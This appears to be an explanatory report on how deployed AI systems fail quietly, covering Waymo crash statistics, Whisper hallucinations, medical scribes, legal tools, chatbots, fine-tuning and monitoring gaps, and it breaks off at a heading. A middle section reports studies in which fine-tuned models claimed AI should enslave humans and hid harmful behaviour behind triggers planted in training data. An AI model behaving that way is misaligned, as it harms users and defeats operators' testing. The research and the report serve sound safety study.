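Waymo says its cars crash much less often than human drivers, and the recalls do not refute this. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports the company's claim that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If this means one-thirteenth as many such crashes per mile, the reduction is 92%.

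Such a comparison divides Waymo's crashes by its miles and compares the result with a benchmark, an estimate of the human crash rate. The benchmark should come from similar streets, because drivers meet more pedestrians in a city centre than on a rural highway. It should also count the same kinds of crash, because people often don't report minor collisions, whereas a driverless car records its own. Leaving those collisions out of the human total would make Waymo look worse, while an unsuitable choice of streets could make it look better. Waymo collected the data and has an interest in the result, so there is good reason to want independent checks. Still, the benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of 13 to eliminate the claimed difference.

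The figure does not apply to every kind of harm. Deaths, for example, are much rarer than injuries. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 1.7 over 170 million miles, with an 18% chance of having none. A fleet with no fatal crashes over that distance might therefore be no better than human drivers at avoiding them.

The 170-million-mile total also combines many versions of the software. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025, while the fleet had the school-bus fault. That is about a tenth of the total, so even if the cars had driven much worse in those weeks, the overall rate would have changed only slightly.

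A driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous in one situation. Suppose human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over a certain distance, one of them beside a stopped school bus, while the fleet has 80 over the same distance, five of them beside stopped school buses. Preventing all five would reduce the fleet's total to 75, a smaller change than the chance variation in such a count, which is about nine either way.

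Waymo's school-bus violations did not raise its crash rate, because none of them caused a collision. A crash rate also leaves out blocked streets and cars that drive through closed roadworks without crashing. Such events can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but an operator has to count them separately.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. But this comparison concerns how a driver would react in "this same situation", so it does not settle whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly while parents were dropping off children and several cars were double-parked. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry, which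 Blad reports covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times. The NTSB is also investigating. Its preliminary findings, as reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), confirm the 17 mph speed but include no judgment on whether it was appropriate.

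## Plausible errors and fine-tuning side effects in language-model products

When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, the company could keep them off freeways. The operator of a language-model product cannot limit how it is used so easily. An insurer may offer a chatbot as a guide to its motor policies, but a customer can still ask it about a headache, and it may well answer.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far, calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the input and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

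P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A language model can take any text as its input x. The hypothetical insurer's fraud model can't score a poem because it needs a repair bill and a garage, but a language model can split the poem into tokens and predict what follows. Operators narrow a language-model product to one task by putting standing instructions before each user's message or by training the model further on that task. Both methods make off-topic answers less likely but don't rule them out.

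The formula also explains why wrong answers look like right ones. It measures how likely a text is, and likely texts are often true, which is why these products are useful. But even when the model has no information about a question, some continuations are still likelier than others, and they have the same grammar and confident tone as a correct answer. In medicine, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, such answers are often indistinguishable from an expert's writing.

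### Transcripts of silence

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, generates a transcript of a recording token by token. The recording determines almost every word when speech is clear, but it provides so little information during a pause that the model may continue with a stock phrase such as "Thank you for watching!"

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed everything twice, checked by hand the cases where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, and found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings (1.4%). When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened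 butter in a mixing bowl to the first transcript and one about egg wash to the second.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of Whisper's hallucinations as harmful because they described violence, made up names or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader. The rest of the transcript was often highly accurate, so a reader had little reason to suspect the hallucination. The true hallucination rate may have been higher than 1.4%, since the method could not catch a hallucinated sentence that was identical in both runs. Hallucinations were more common in transcripts of people who paused a lot, as people with aphasia often do.

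The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy hides this kind of mistake. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a patient says 1,000 words, and the software gets them all right but adds a ten-word sentence about a drug she has never taken. The word error rate is 1%, the same as for ten misspelt place names. For a silent recording N is zero, and the measure is undefined.

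Researchers therefore count how often Whisper produces any text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, large-v3, did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% on a different collection of recordings. The researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany invented text, and altering those patterns during transcription reduced the rate to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

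A fault in Whisper can also affect products that don't use Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) praises the model's transcription of speech and notes that developers trained two other models, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on its transcripts. Those models may also have learned Whisper's tendency to insert text during silences.

### Doctors' notes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and approve. The condensing adds a source of error, because the software may leave out important information.

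In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes. They judged the notes highly accurate overall and clinically useful, but every product made mistakes. Omissions accounted for 83.8% of the errors, and the median ranged from one per consultation for the best product to six for the worst. Inventions accounted for 7.8%, including a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker. Four doctors rated 18.8% of the inventions as severe, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors.

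The number of errors also depended on the type of consultation. The median note about a headache with a clear diagnosis had no errors, while the median note about a rash that the doctor was unsure about had five. Each product also wrote notes of roughly constant length, so the note for an 11-minute consultation was about as long as the note for a five-minute one and left out more of the consultation.

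Some of the best evidence from real patients comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of them. Two-thirds of the rated notes had no faults. The doctors found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated notes were typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with such errors in two months.

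These doctors were volunteers who judged notes on their own patients, usually a few hours after the visit. They relied on memory instead of comparing the note with a recording, so they may have missed some omissions. They made no edits to 15% of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided figures, though many of those drafts may not have needed any.

Error rates for scribes are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences, by Asgari and colleagues, that found inventions in 1.47% of them. That seems much lower than 11.5% of notes. But if a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the chance that the note contains at least one is

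1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 26%.

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would mean fewer notes are affected than if errors were spread evenly. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 38% said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said they were more common with patients who had complex histories. About half the doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant.

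Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribes for its health service after testing every supplier on the same two simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one consultation.

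These products won approval because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the main scoring stage, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 159. The pass mark was 371 with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed by up to 139 points. The evaluators also did not watch suppliers produce their notes. Suppliers had to declare the notes unedited, but they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best version. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they revealed faults in every approved product.

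The responsible minister replied that medical practitioners would always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research group, also considered the errors manageable if buyers choose carefully and people check the output. The minister's defence relies on busy people finding mistakes in fluent text, but at the time of the audit the software did not have to make doctors confirm that they had read a note.

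### Legal research

Legal research tools try to reduce invented answers with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for passages that match the lawyer's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with citations. This makes a true answer more likely, but the search can return the wrong cases, and the model can misstate a real case while citing it correctly.

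*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published test of such commercial tools, which used more than 200 questions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the researchers, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so about a third of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The legal tools were therefore a clear improvement on GPT-4, and the researchers also recorded sound and detailed answers from them.

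With 200 questions, chance alone could move a rate of 17% by about five percentage points either way. The researchers also designed the questions to probe the tools, so a lawyer with routine questions might see fewer errors. But a lawyer rarely asks only one question. If errors are independent and the error rate is 17%, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is 84%.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the test with caution because it appears to cover earlier versions of the products. The figures therefore don't give the error rate of the tools on sale in 2026, which could be higher or lower. Unlike a doctor who reads a note without a recording, a lawyer can open the cited case to check it, though this takes up some of the time the lawyer hoped to save.

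### Customer service

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot correctly said that the airline offered them and linked to the right page. It also said that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. According to the linked page, they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the refund, and an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

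The chatbot's error went unnoticed until a customer complained. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one page against another.

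The Air Canada case is weak evidence about language models, because nobody has established that the chatbot used one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* says it is unclear whether it used AI at all. A person could have typed the wrong rule into a scripted reply. But the ruling applies to any chatbot, so it gives operators a financial reason to test whether plausible answers are correct.

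In July 2024, more than 100 Taco Bell drive-through restaurants in the US were using voice-ordering software, and company officials credited it with more accurate orders, shorter waits and higher profits (Morris, 2024, *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*). Later that year, the finance chief of Yum Brands, Taco Bell's owner, said the software had processed over 2 million "successful orders" to date in more than 300 restaurants, according to PYMNTS's *Yum! Brands Says It Took 2 Million Voice AI Orders in Q3*.

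The success rate cannot be calculated from the number of successful orders alone. About 2 million successful orders would mean about 105,000 failures if the success rate were 95%, and about 857,000 if it were 70%. The count may also include orders that an employee stepped in to finish.

In 2025, Yum put a second system, developed with the chip company Nvidia, into about 500 restaurants. Restaurant Dive reports that by August Yum had to slow down and reconsider, after customers complained and pranksters placed enormous orders, including one for 18,000 cups of water. An employee would know this was a joke, but the software accepted it. A simple quantity limit outside the language model could have stopped the order. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reports that the chain's technology chief described good and bad experiences and was considering which tasks should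 stay with staff.

In July 2026 Taco Bell extended its agreement with Omilia, which had supplied its voice-ordering software since 2023. By then the software took orders at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. Omilia says these orders take no longer than those taken by people, and that restaurants with the software keep their employees longer, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* cites a mystery-shopper test in which employees intervened in 30% of orders at Taco Bell and 3% at Bojangles, another chain. The article prominently features Bojangles' supplier, a competitor of Omilia, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. At a drive-through, at least, customers discover most mistakes within minutes, when they look in the bag.

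### When the supplier changes the model

Many operators rent their language model from a supplier. Their software sends each request over the internet, along with the name of a model, and gets text back. The supplier can replace the model behind that name while the operator's code and instructions stay the same, and the usual health checks don't detect the change.

Suppose a clinic's AI scribe leaves out the family history in 2% of notes. The supplier switches to a model that writes shorter notes, which most doctors prefer, and the omission rate rises to 8%. If the clinic produces 1,000 notes a month, it gets 60 more incomplete notes each month, all of them well written. The clinic has changed nothing itself, so it has no reason to repeat the tests it ran before buying the scribe.

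The new model may cause this problem even if it is better on average, because the clinic chose its instructions and checks to suit the old one. The clinic can't rely on the supplier to notice first, since even OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update. A scribe company may also rent its model from another developer, in which case the clinic has no direct contract with whoever made the change.

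Taylor and colleagues warn that scribes may drift in this way, and their health system has made long-term monitoring a priority as a precaution, though their pilot does not document such a change. A change would be hard to trace because, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* explains, the models are proprietary and a clinic can judge them only by their output. The five researchers behind the Whisper study face the same difficulty when auditing speech software. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), they call for auditing methods that suit rapidly changing software. Their Whisper results from May 2023 describe the model OpenAI was serving that month.

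Some suppliers offer fixed, dated versions of their models, which let an operator decide when to move to a newer version, at least until the supplier withdraws the old one. An operator can also keep a set of test cases and rerun them regularly. If the clinic kept 200 recordings with carefully checked notes, it would expect the family history to be missing from about four of the old model's notes and 16 of the new model's.

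### Fine-tuning for one task

Operators can also change a model themselves. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, such as a few thousand customer emails with good replies. If xᵢ is an email, yᵢ the reply and θ the model's internal weights, training adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which is small when the model gives the example replies a high probability. The sum covers only the operator's examples. But the model uses the same weights for every other subject, so its answers there can change too, and L(θ) would not register it. A test on further customer emails would not register it either. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described in medical models, where versions with equal test scores behaved differently elsewhere.

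*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., February 2025) first reported an experiment in fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extended it. Each answer in the training data consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned security. In one example, the assistant was asked for a function to copy a file and supplied code that also let every user of the computer alter the copy.

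The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer to these questions. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model.

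The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They trained other models on control datasets to find out which part of the data caused it.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | 0% harmful |
| Insecure code, with no mention of the flaws | 20% harmful |
| Secure code for similar requests | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a class | No similar effect |
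| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar effect, but the model obeys harmful requests |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Harmful, most often when the question resembles the training format |
| Number sequences from an ordinary model | Zero or near zero |

The fourth row is the most informative because it used the same code as the second row, which shows that flawed code alone does not cause the effect. The two rows differ in whether the assistant behaves badly by secretly giving a customer unsafe code or helps by supplying it for a lesson. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples.

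Ordinary safety tests can easily miss this effect. They often check that a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and the insecure-code models usually did refuse these but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Some models also seemed unaffected in plain conversation but gave harmful answers when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code. An operator whose product writes code could therefore test a model in conversation, find nothing wrong and release it.

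In another variant, the harmful behaviour appeared only if the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and see no harmful answers. Someone could create such a model by planting examples in an operator's training data.

### Why the behaviour spreads

One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share the same machinery inside a model. At any moment the network's activity is a long list of numbers, h, and researchers have found directions v in that list that correspond to traits such as malice. They can weaken a trait by replacing h with

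h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Betley and colleagues cite several studies in which such a change reduced the harmful answers. One study found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthened and that later became active on unrelated questions. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the harmful answers, though it doesn't explain why training strengthens it instead of teaching only the coding habit.

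Training a model on one bad habit may affect its behaviour broadly because the general lesson is easier to learn. To become careless only in code, a model has to learn both the carelessness and where it applies. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an unsigned blog post, summarises a study in which the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was less affected by disturbances. According to the post, AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict the broad effect.

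*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training. That cannot fully explain it, because Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had not yet been trained for safety or to follow instructions, and it gave harmful answers after insecure code but not after secure code. They warn against relying on the exact rates for this model because it replied to everything in code, which made it hard to distinguish harmful answers from merely insecure ones.

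Other teams have replicated the effect with training data on medicine, finance, law, car maintenance and extreme sports, and up to 40% of the trained models' answers were harmful. The effect appears in several families of models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and usually grows with model size. A tiny change to the weights can cause it. One method adds the product of two lists of numbers to a table of weights, so changing a 5,000 by 5,000 table requires training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A single such addition was enough to produce the effect.

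### How far the experiments apply to products

These are laboratory results, and no deployed product is publicly known to have failed this way. Betley and colleagues point out that companies often fine-tune models for narrow tasks, so the problem could reach deployed products. The GPT-4o flattery update did reach the public, but it was a different kind of failure because OpenAI was training a general assistant.

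The experiments also used unusually bad data. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A company that trains on its employees' emails, a few of which contain poor advice, may be well below that threshold, though the threshold could differ for other tasks and models. Most of the datasets were at least partly written by language models. When researchers trained a model on wrong answers written by people, it became broadly misaligned but also often incoherent, which an operator would be more likely to notice. Betley and colleagues add that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

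Even so, a side effect could go unnoticed in a narrow product for a long time. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model to answer 10,000 customer messages a month, and one message in 200 is about something else. If the model answered 20% of those 50 messages harmfully, as GPT-4o did in the experiment, the insurer would send out ten harmful answers a month. A random check of 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. The real rate would probably be lower, because the researchers chose questions that tend to reveal the problem.

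In experiments, mixing enough good examples into the training data can prevent the effect, and a short second round of training on good examples reduces it, even if those examples come from another subject. Stopping training early is less promising. When Betley and colleagues tested an open model every ten steps, it had begun to learn the coding task before the harmful answers became distinguishable. Both then increased together, so there was no obvious point to stop training that would preserve the skill but avoid the side effect.

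An operator can also compare the model before and after fine-tuning on questions outside its task, both in plain conversation and in the format the product uses. If 300 such questions produce no harmful answers, the operator can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%. That applies only to the kinds of question the operator asks, so a model with a hidden trigger could still pass.

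## Why operators miss failures in their own systems

Operators are often not the first to learn of a failure in their own system, even though they have its inputs, its outputs and their customers' complaints. Their records may not include the outcome that would reveal a mistake, and averages may hide the people affected. Some operators do not count errors at all. Others rely on employees to catch errors, but those employees may trust the software too much.

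### Outcomes that never enter the records

Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 1,000 loan applicants. It approves 600, and 5% of them default. It refuses the other 400, although 320 of them would have repaid.

| | Would repay | Would default | What the lender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 | Both numbers |
| Refused | 320 | 80 | Only that it refused 400 people |

The lender sees that 95% of its borrowers repay, so it has reason to be pleased with the model. But four out of five people it refused would have repaid. No record shows this, and the lender's books would look the same if only 100 of the 400 would have repaid.

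A lender learns which of the borrowers it accepted fail to repay, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The hypothetical insurer's selective labels hid the opposite mistake, which was paying fraudulent claims.

Refusing someone who would probably have repaid can still make business sense. If 80 of 400 people would default, lending to all 400 is profitable only when the average default costs less than four times the profit on a repaid loan. But the lender can't do this calculation because it doesn't know how many would default.

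Retraining on the lender's own records does not correct the mistake. If the model refuses nearly all self-employed applicants, the next version will be trained on almost no self-employed borrowers and may go on refusing them. The lender could instead approve 50 of the 400 at random. About 40 would repay, giving an estimated repayment rate for the group of 80%, plus or minus 11 percentage points, but the lender would have to accept losses on the ten or so who defaulted. Credit-bureau records are a cheaper source because they show whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid, though those loans may have different terms.

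Labels in consumer credit can take years to arrive, and the delay can mislead a growing lender even if they all arrive in the end. Suppose a lender has 6,000 older loans that have all ended, with a default rate of 5%. It expands into a new region and makes another 6,000 loans, of which 8% will eventually default but only 1% have done so yet. Its books now show 360 defaults in 12,000 loans, or 3%. The default rate seems to have fallen, but it will eventually reach 6.5%. The lender could detect the problem by comparing loans at the same age. If only 0.6% of the older loans had defaulted at that age, the 1% rate would suggest that the new loans are riskier.

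### Averages that hide a failing group

Even complete and punctual labels can mislead an operator that looks only at the total. A model that is right on 96% of most cases, but on only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of them, has an overall accuracy of

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 94.2%.

Out of 10,000 cases, the model gets 380 wrong in the large group and 200 wrong in the small one. The small group has 5% of the cases but 34% of the errors.

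If the model used to be right on 96% of the small group too, the drop to 60% lowers its overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. An operator that checks 500 random cases a month has a margin of error of about two points either way, so it could easily attribute the drop to chance. But about 25 of those cases come from the small group, and the model would now get about ten of them wrong, compared with one before. The operator could notice this in the data it already has by counting the group separately. If it counts dozens of groups, though, some will look bad by chance, and it will need a second sample to confirm the result.

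An operator can break down its results only by facts that somebody has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines groups that the labels do not distinguish. One example involves a model trained to detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air escaping into the chest. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The model had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

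Patients without a chest drain most need a diagnosis, because the others are already being treated. The model used the drain as a shortcut, much as Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders. The labels recorded only whether a patient had a pneumothorax, so no breakdown by label would have exposed the shortcut, and someone had to look at the images and mark the drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label them, experts can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, or software can cluster similar images. A list will omit any group the experts didn't think of, and a pattern or cluster may have no medical meaning, so the methods work better together than alone.

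### People whom several systems misjudge

A customer whom one company's software misjudges can sometimes go to a competitor. This helps only if the competitor's software makes different mistakes. Suppose that three companies sell speech-recognition products and each product fails for 100 out of 1,000 users. If the failures were independent, all three products would fail for

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 user.

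If the products share weaknesses, they might all fail for the same 100 people. Each company would measure 90% accuracy whether or not these failures overlapped, so none of them could detect the overlap from its own data.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of HAPI, a collection of results from commercial systems between 2020 and 2022. HAPI covers nine systems, three each for text, images and speech, with 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points. In every setting, all three systems failed or succeeded together on the same case more often than expected.

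Some of this overlap in errors is unsurprising, because a mumbled recording is hard for any system and a wrong label makes every correct system appear to fail. Shared errors do not prove that the products have a common flaw, such as the same training data. But whatever the reason, someone who gets wrong results from every system has no better product to switch to.

When one company's system became more accurate, the gains went disproportionately to cases that its competitors already handled correctly. The company would see its accuracy rise and could reasonably call the new version better, even if it had done little for the people whom its competitors' systems also failed.

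The researchers also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The models agreed, whether right or wrong, more often than expected on darker skin and slightly less often than expected on light skin. The dermatologists' predictions showed no such racial difference, which suggests that harder photographs do not fully explain the pattern, though two doctors are a small comparison group.

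It remains unclear how many people these shared errors affect in practice. Connor Toups, the paper's lead author, told Stanford HAI that his team did not know where the commercial systems were in use or who their users were. Three systems can misunderstand the same clip in a dataset without any one person having tried all three products.

### Errors that nobody counts

Some operators have evidence that their systems are failing but do not examine it. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of this in December 2023. According to the agency's settlement announcement, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers.

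Cameras compared customers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people. If two images were similar enough, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people in the database, employees were told to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally did not include the software's confidence score, so employees could not use it to tell weak matches from strong ones.

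In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had tried the system in a few stores before expanding it but had not measured how often it matched the wrong person. An internal presentation in favour of the expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". In its contract, the first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. Its software could not record whether an alert was correct, and Rite Aid set up no procedure of its own for doing so.

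A second supplier's software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match". Rite Aid required them to record an outcome for every alert, but the FTC alleged that it did not enforce the rule. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, but they still reported thousands of false matches.

Nobody can calculate the error rate when so many outcomes are missing. Suppose employees receive 3,000 alerts, record an outcome for 1,000 and mark 400 of those as wrong. The system was wrong 13% of the time if every unrecorded alert was right, and 80% of the time if every unrecorded alert was wrong. Employees might have reported mostly the mistakes, because those annoyed them, or they might have missed the mistakes because the customer left the store.

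Even without recorded outcomes, Rite Aid could have found many suspicious alerts. The FTC counted more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. One photograph, which a store in the Bronx added in May 2020, had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts and marked all of those as bad matches, but the photograph stayed in use.

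A match 100 miles away can be correct, since people travel, but over 2,000 alerts came so soon after a match to the same photograph at a distant store that one person could not plausibly have caused both. Rite Aid could have listed such cases each week using only the store's address, the time and the photograph's number. In Bajaj's terms, the alleged blindness was incidental, since Rite Aid already had the information.

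Rite Aid could also have learned about false matches from complaints. One mother told the company that employees had stopped and searched her 11-year-old daughter because of a false match. But Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used face recognition, and the FTC alleged that it had instructed employees to keep this secret. Customers who were asked to leave therefore had little reason to suspect the software.

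Rite Aid said "we fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations". It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The two sides settled when the complaint was filed, so no court tested the allegations.

Under the proposed settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for surveillance for five years and would have to delete its face recognition images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used another biometric system, it would have to tell customers when it acted against them because of the system's output, and answer their complaints in writing. The notices and complaints would give the company evidence of whether the system's outputs were correct, which it had allegedly lacked.

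### How many failures are silent

Rite Aid's false matches could continue for months without setting off any alarm. Bajaj counted 19 such silent failures among 36 public incidents (53%), though the share varies widely with the type of failure.

| Type of failure in Bajaj's scheme | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
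| Evaluation and monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 |

None of the infrastructure failures were silent, which is plausible because ordinary monitoring detects when a crashed server stops responding. The five evaluation failures are less informative because Bajaj defines that class as failures of the measuring system itself and treats all of them as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 failures (45%) were silent.

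Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with her on the type of failure every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Bajaj discloses that this engineer had also written one of the related studies the paper cites.

The way the incidents were chosen limits the 53% figure more than the small sample does. They come from court records, regulators, academic papers, company reports and the press, which mostly cover serious harm. The true share of silent failures could be lower, because failures that an alarm catches within minutes rarely make the news, or higher, because failures that nobody discovers never do. The incidents also include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999 and is not usually thought of as AI. The figure therefore describes these 36 incidents and is not an estimate for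 deployed systems in general.

### Reviewers who trust the software

Many operators rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, as Ontario's government did when it approved AI scribes for doctors. This works only if the reviewer can disagree with the software when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's advice too much weight, by following a wrong suggestion or overlooking a problem the computer did not flag.

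Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured this bias in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

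The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, as the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to about 45%. No patients were at risk in this experiment, and radiologists may take more care with real patients.

An operator could miss this effect by looking at its reviewers' average accuracy. Suppose that the software is right on 95% of cases and the most experienced radiologists behave as they did in the experiment. Their overall accuracy is

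0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 80%,

only two points lower than if every suggestion were right. Nor can an operator learn much from how often reviewers accept the software's suggestions. A 98% acceptance rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking it.

Training people to use AI may not stop them from missing its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice on every case scored 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

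Human review can also work well. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), nearly 106,000 women had breast screening either with the usual two radiologists or with AI support. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The AI-supported group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds and the other group had 1.76, so AI support was no worse at preventing missed cancers. The trial tested the software and the radiologists together, which is the comparison an operator needs, but it did not test what would happen if the software became less accurate.

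### Too many false alarms

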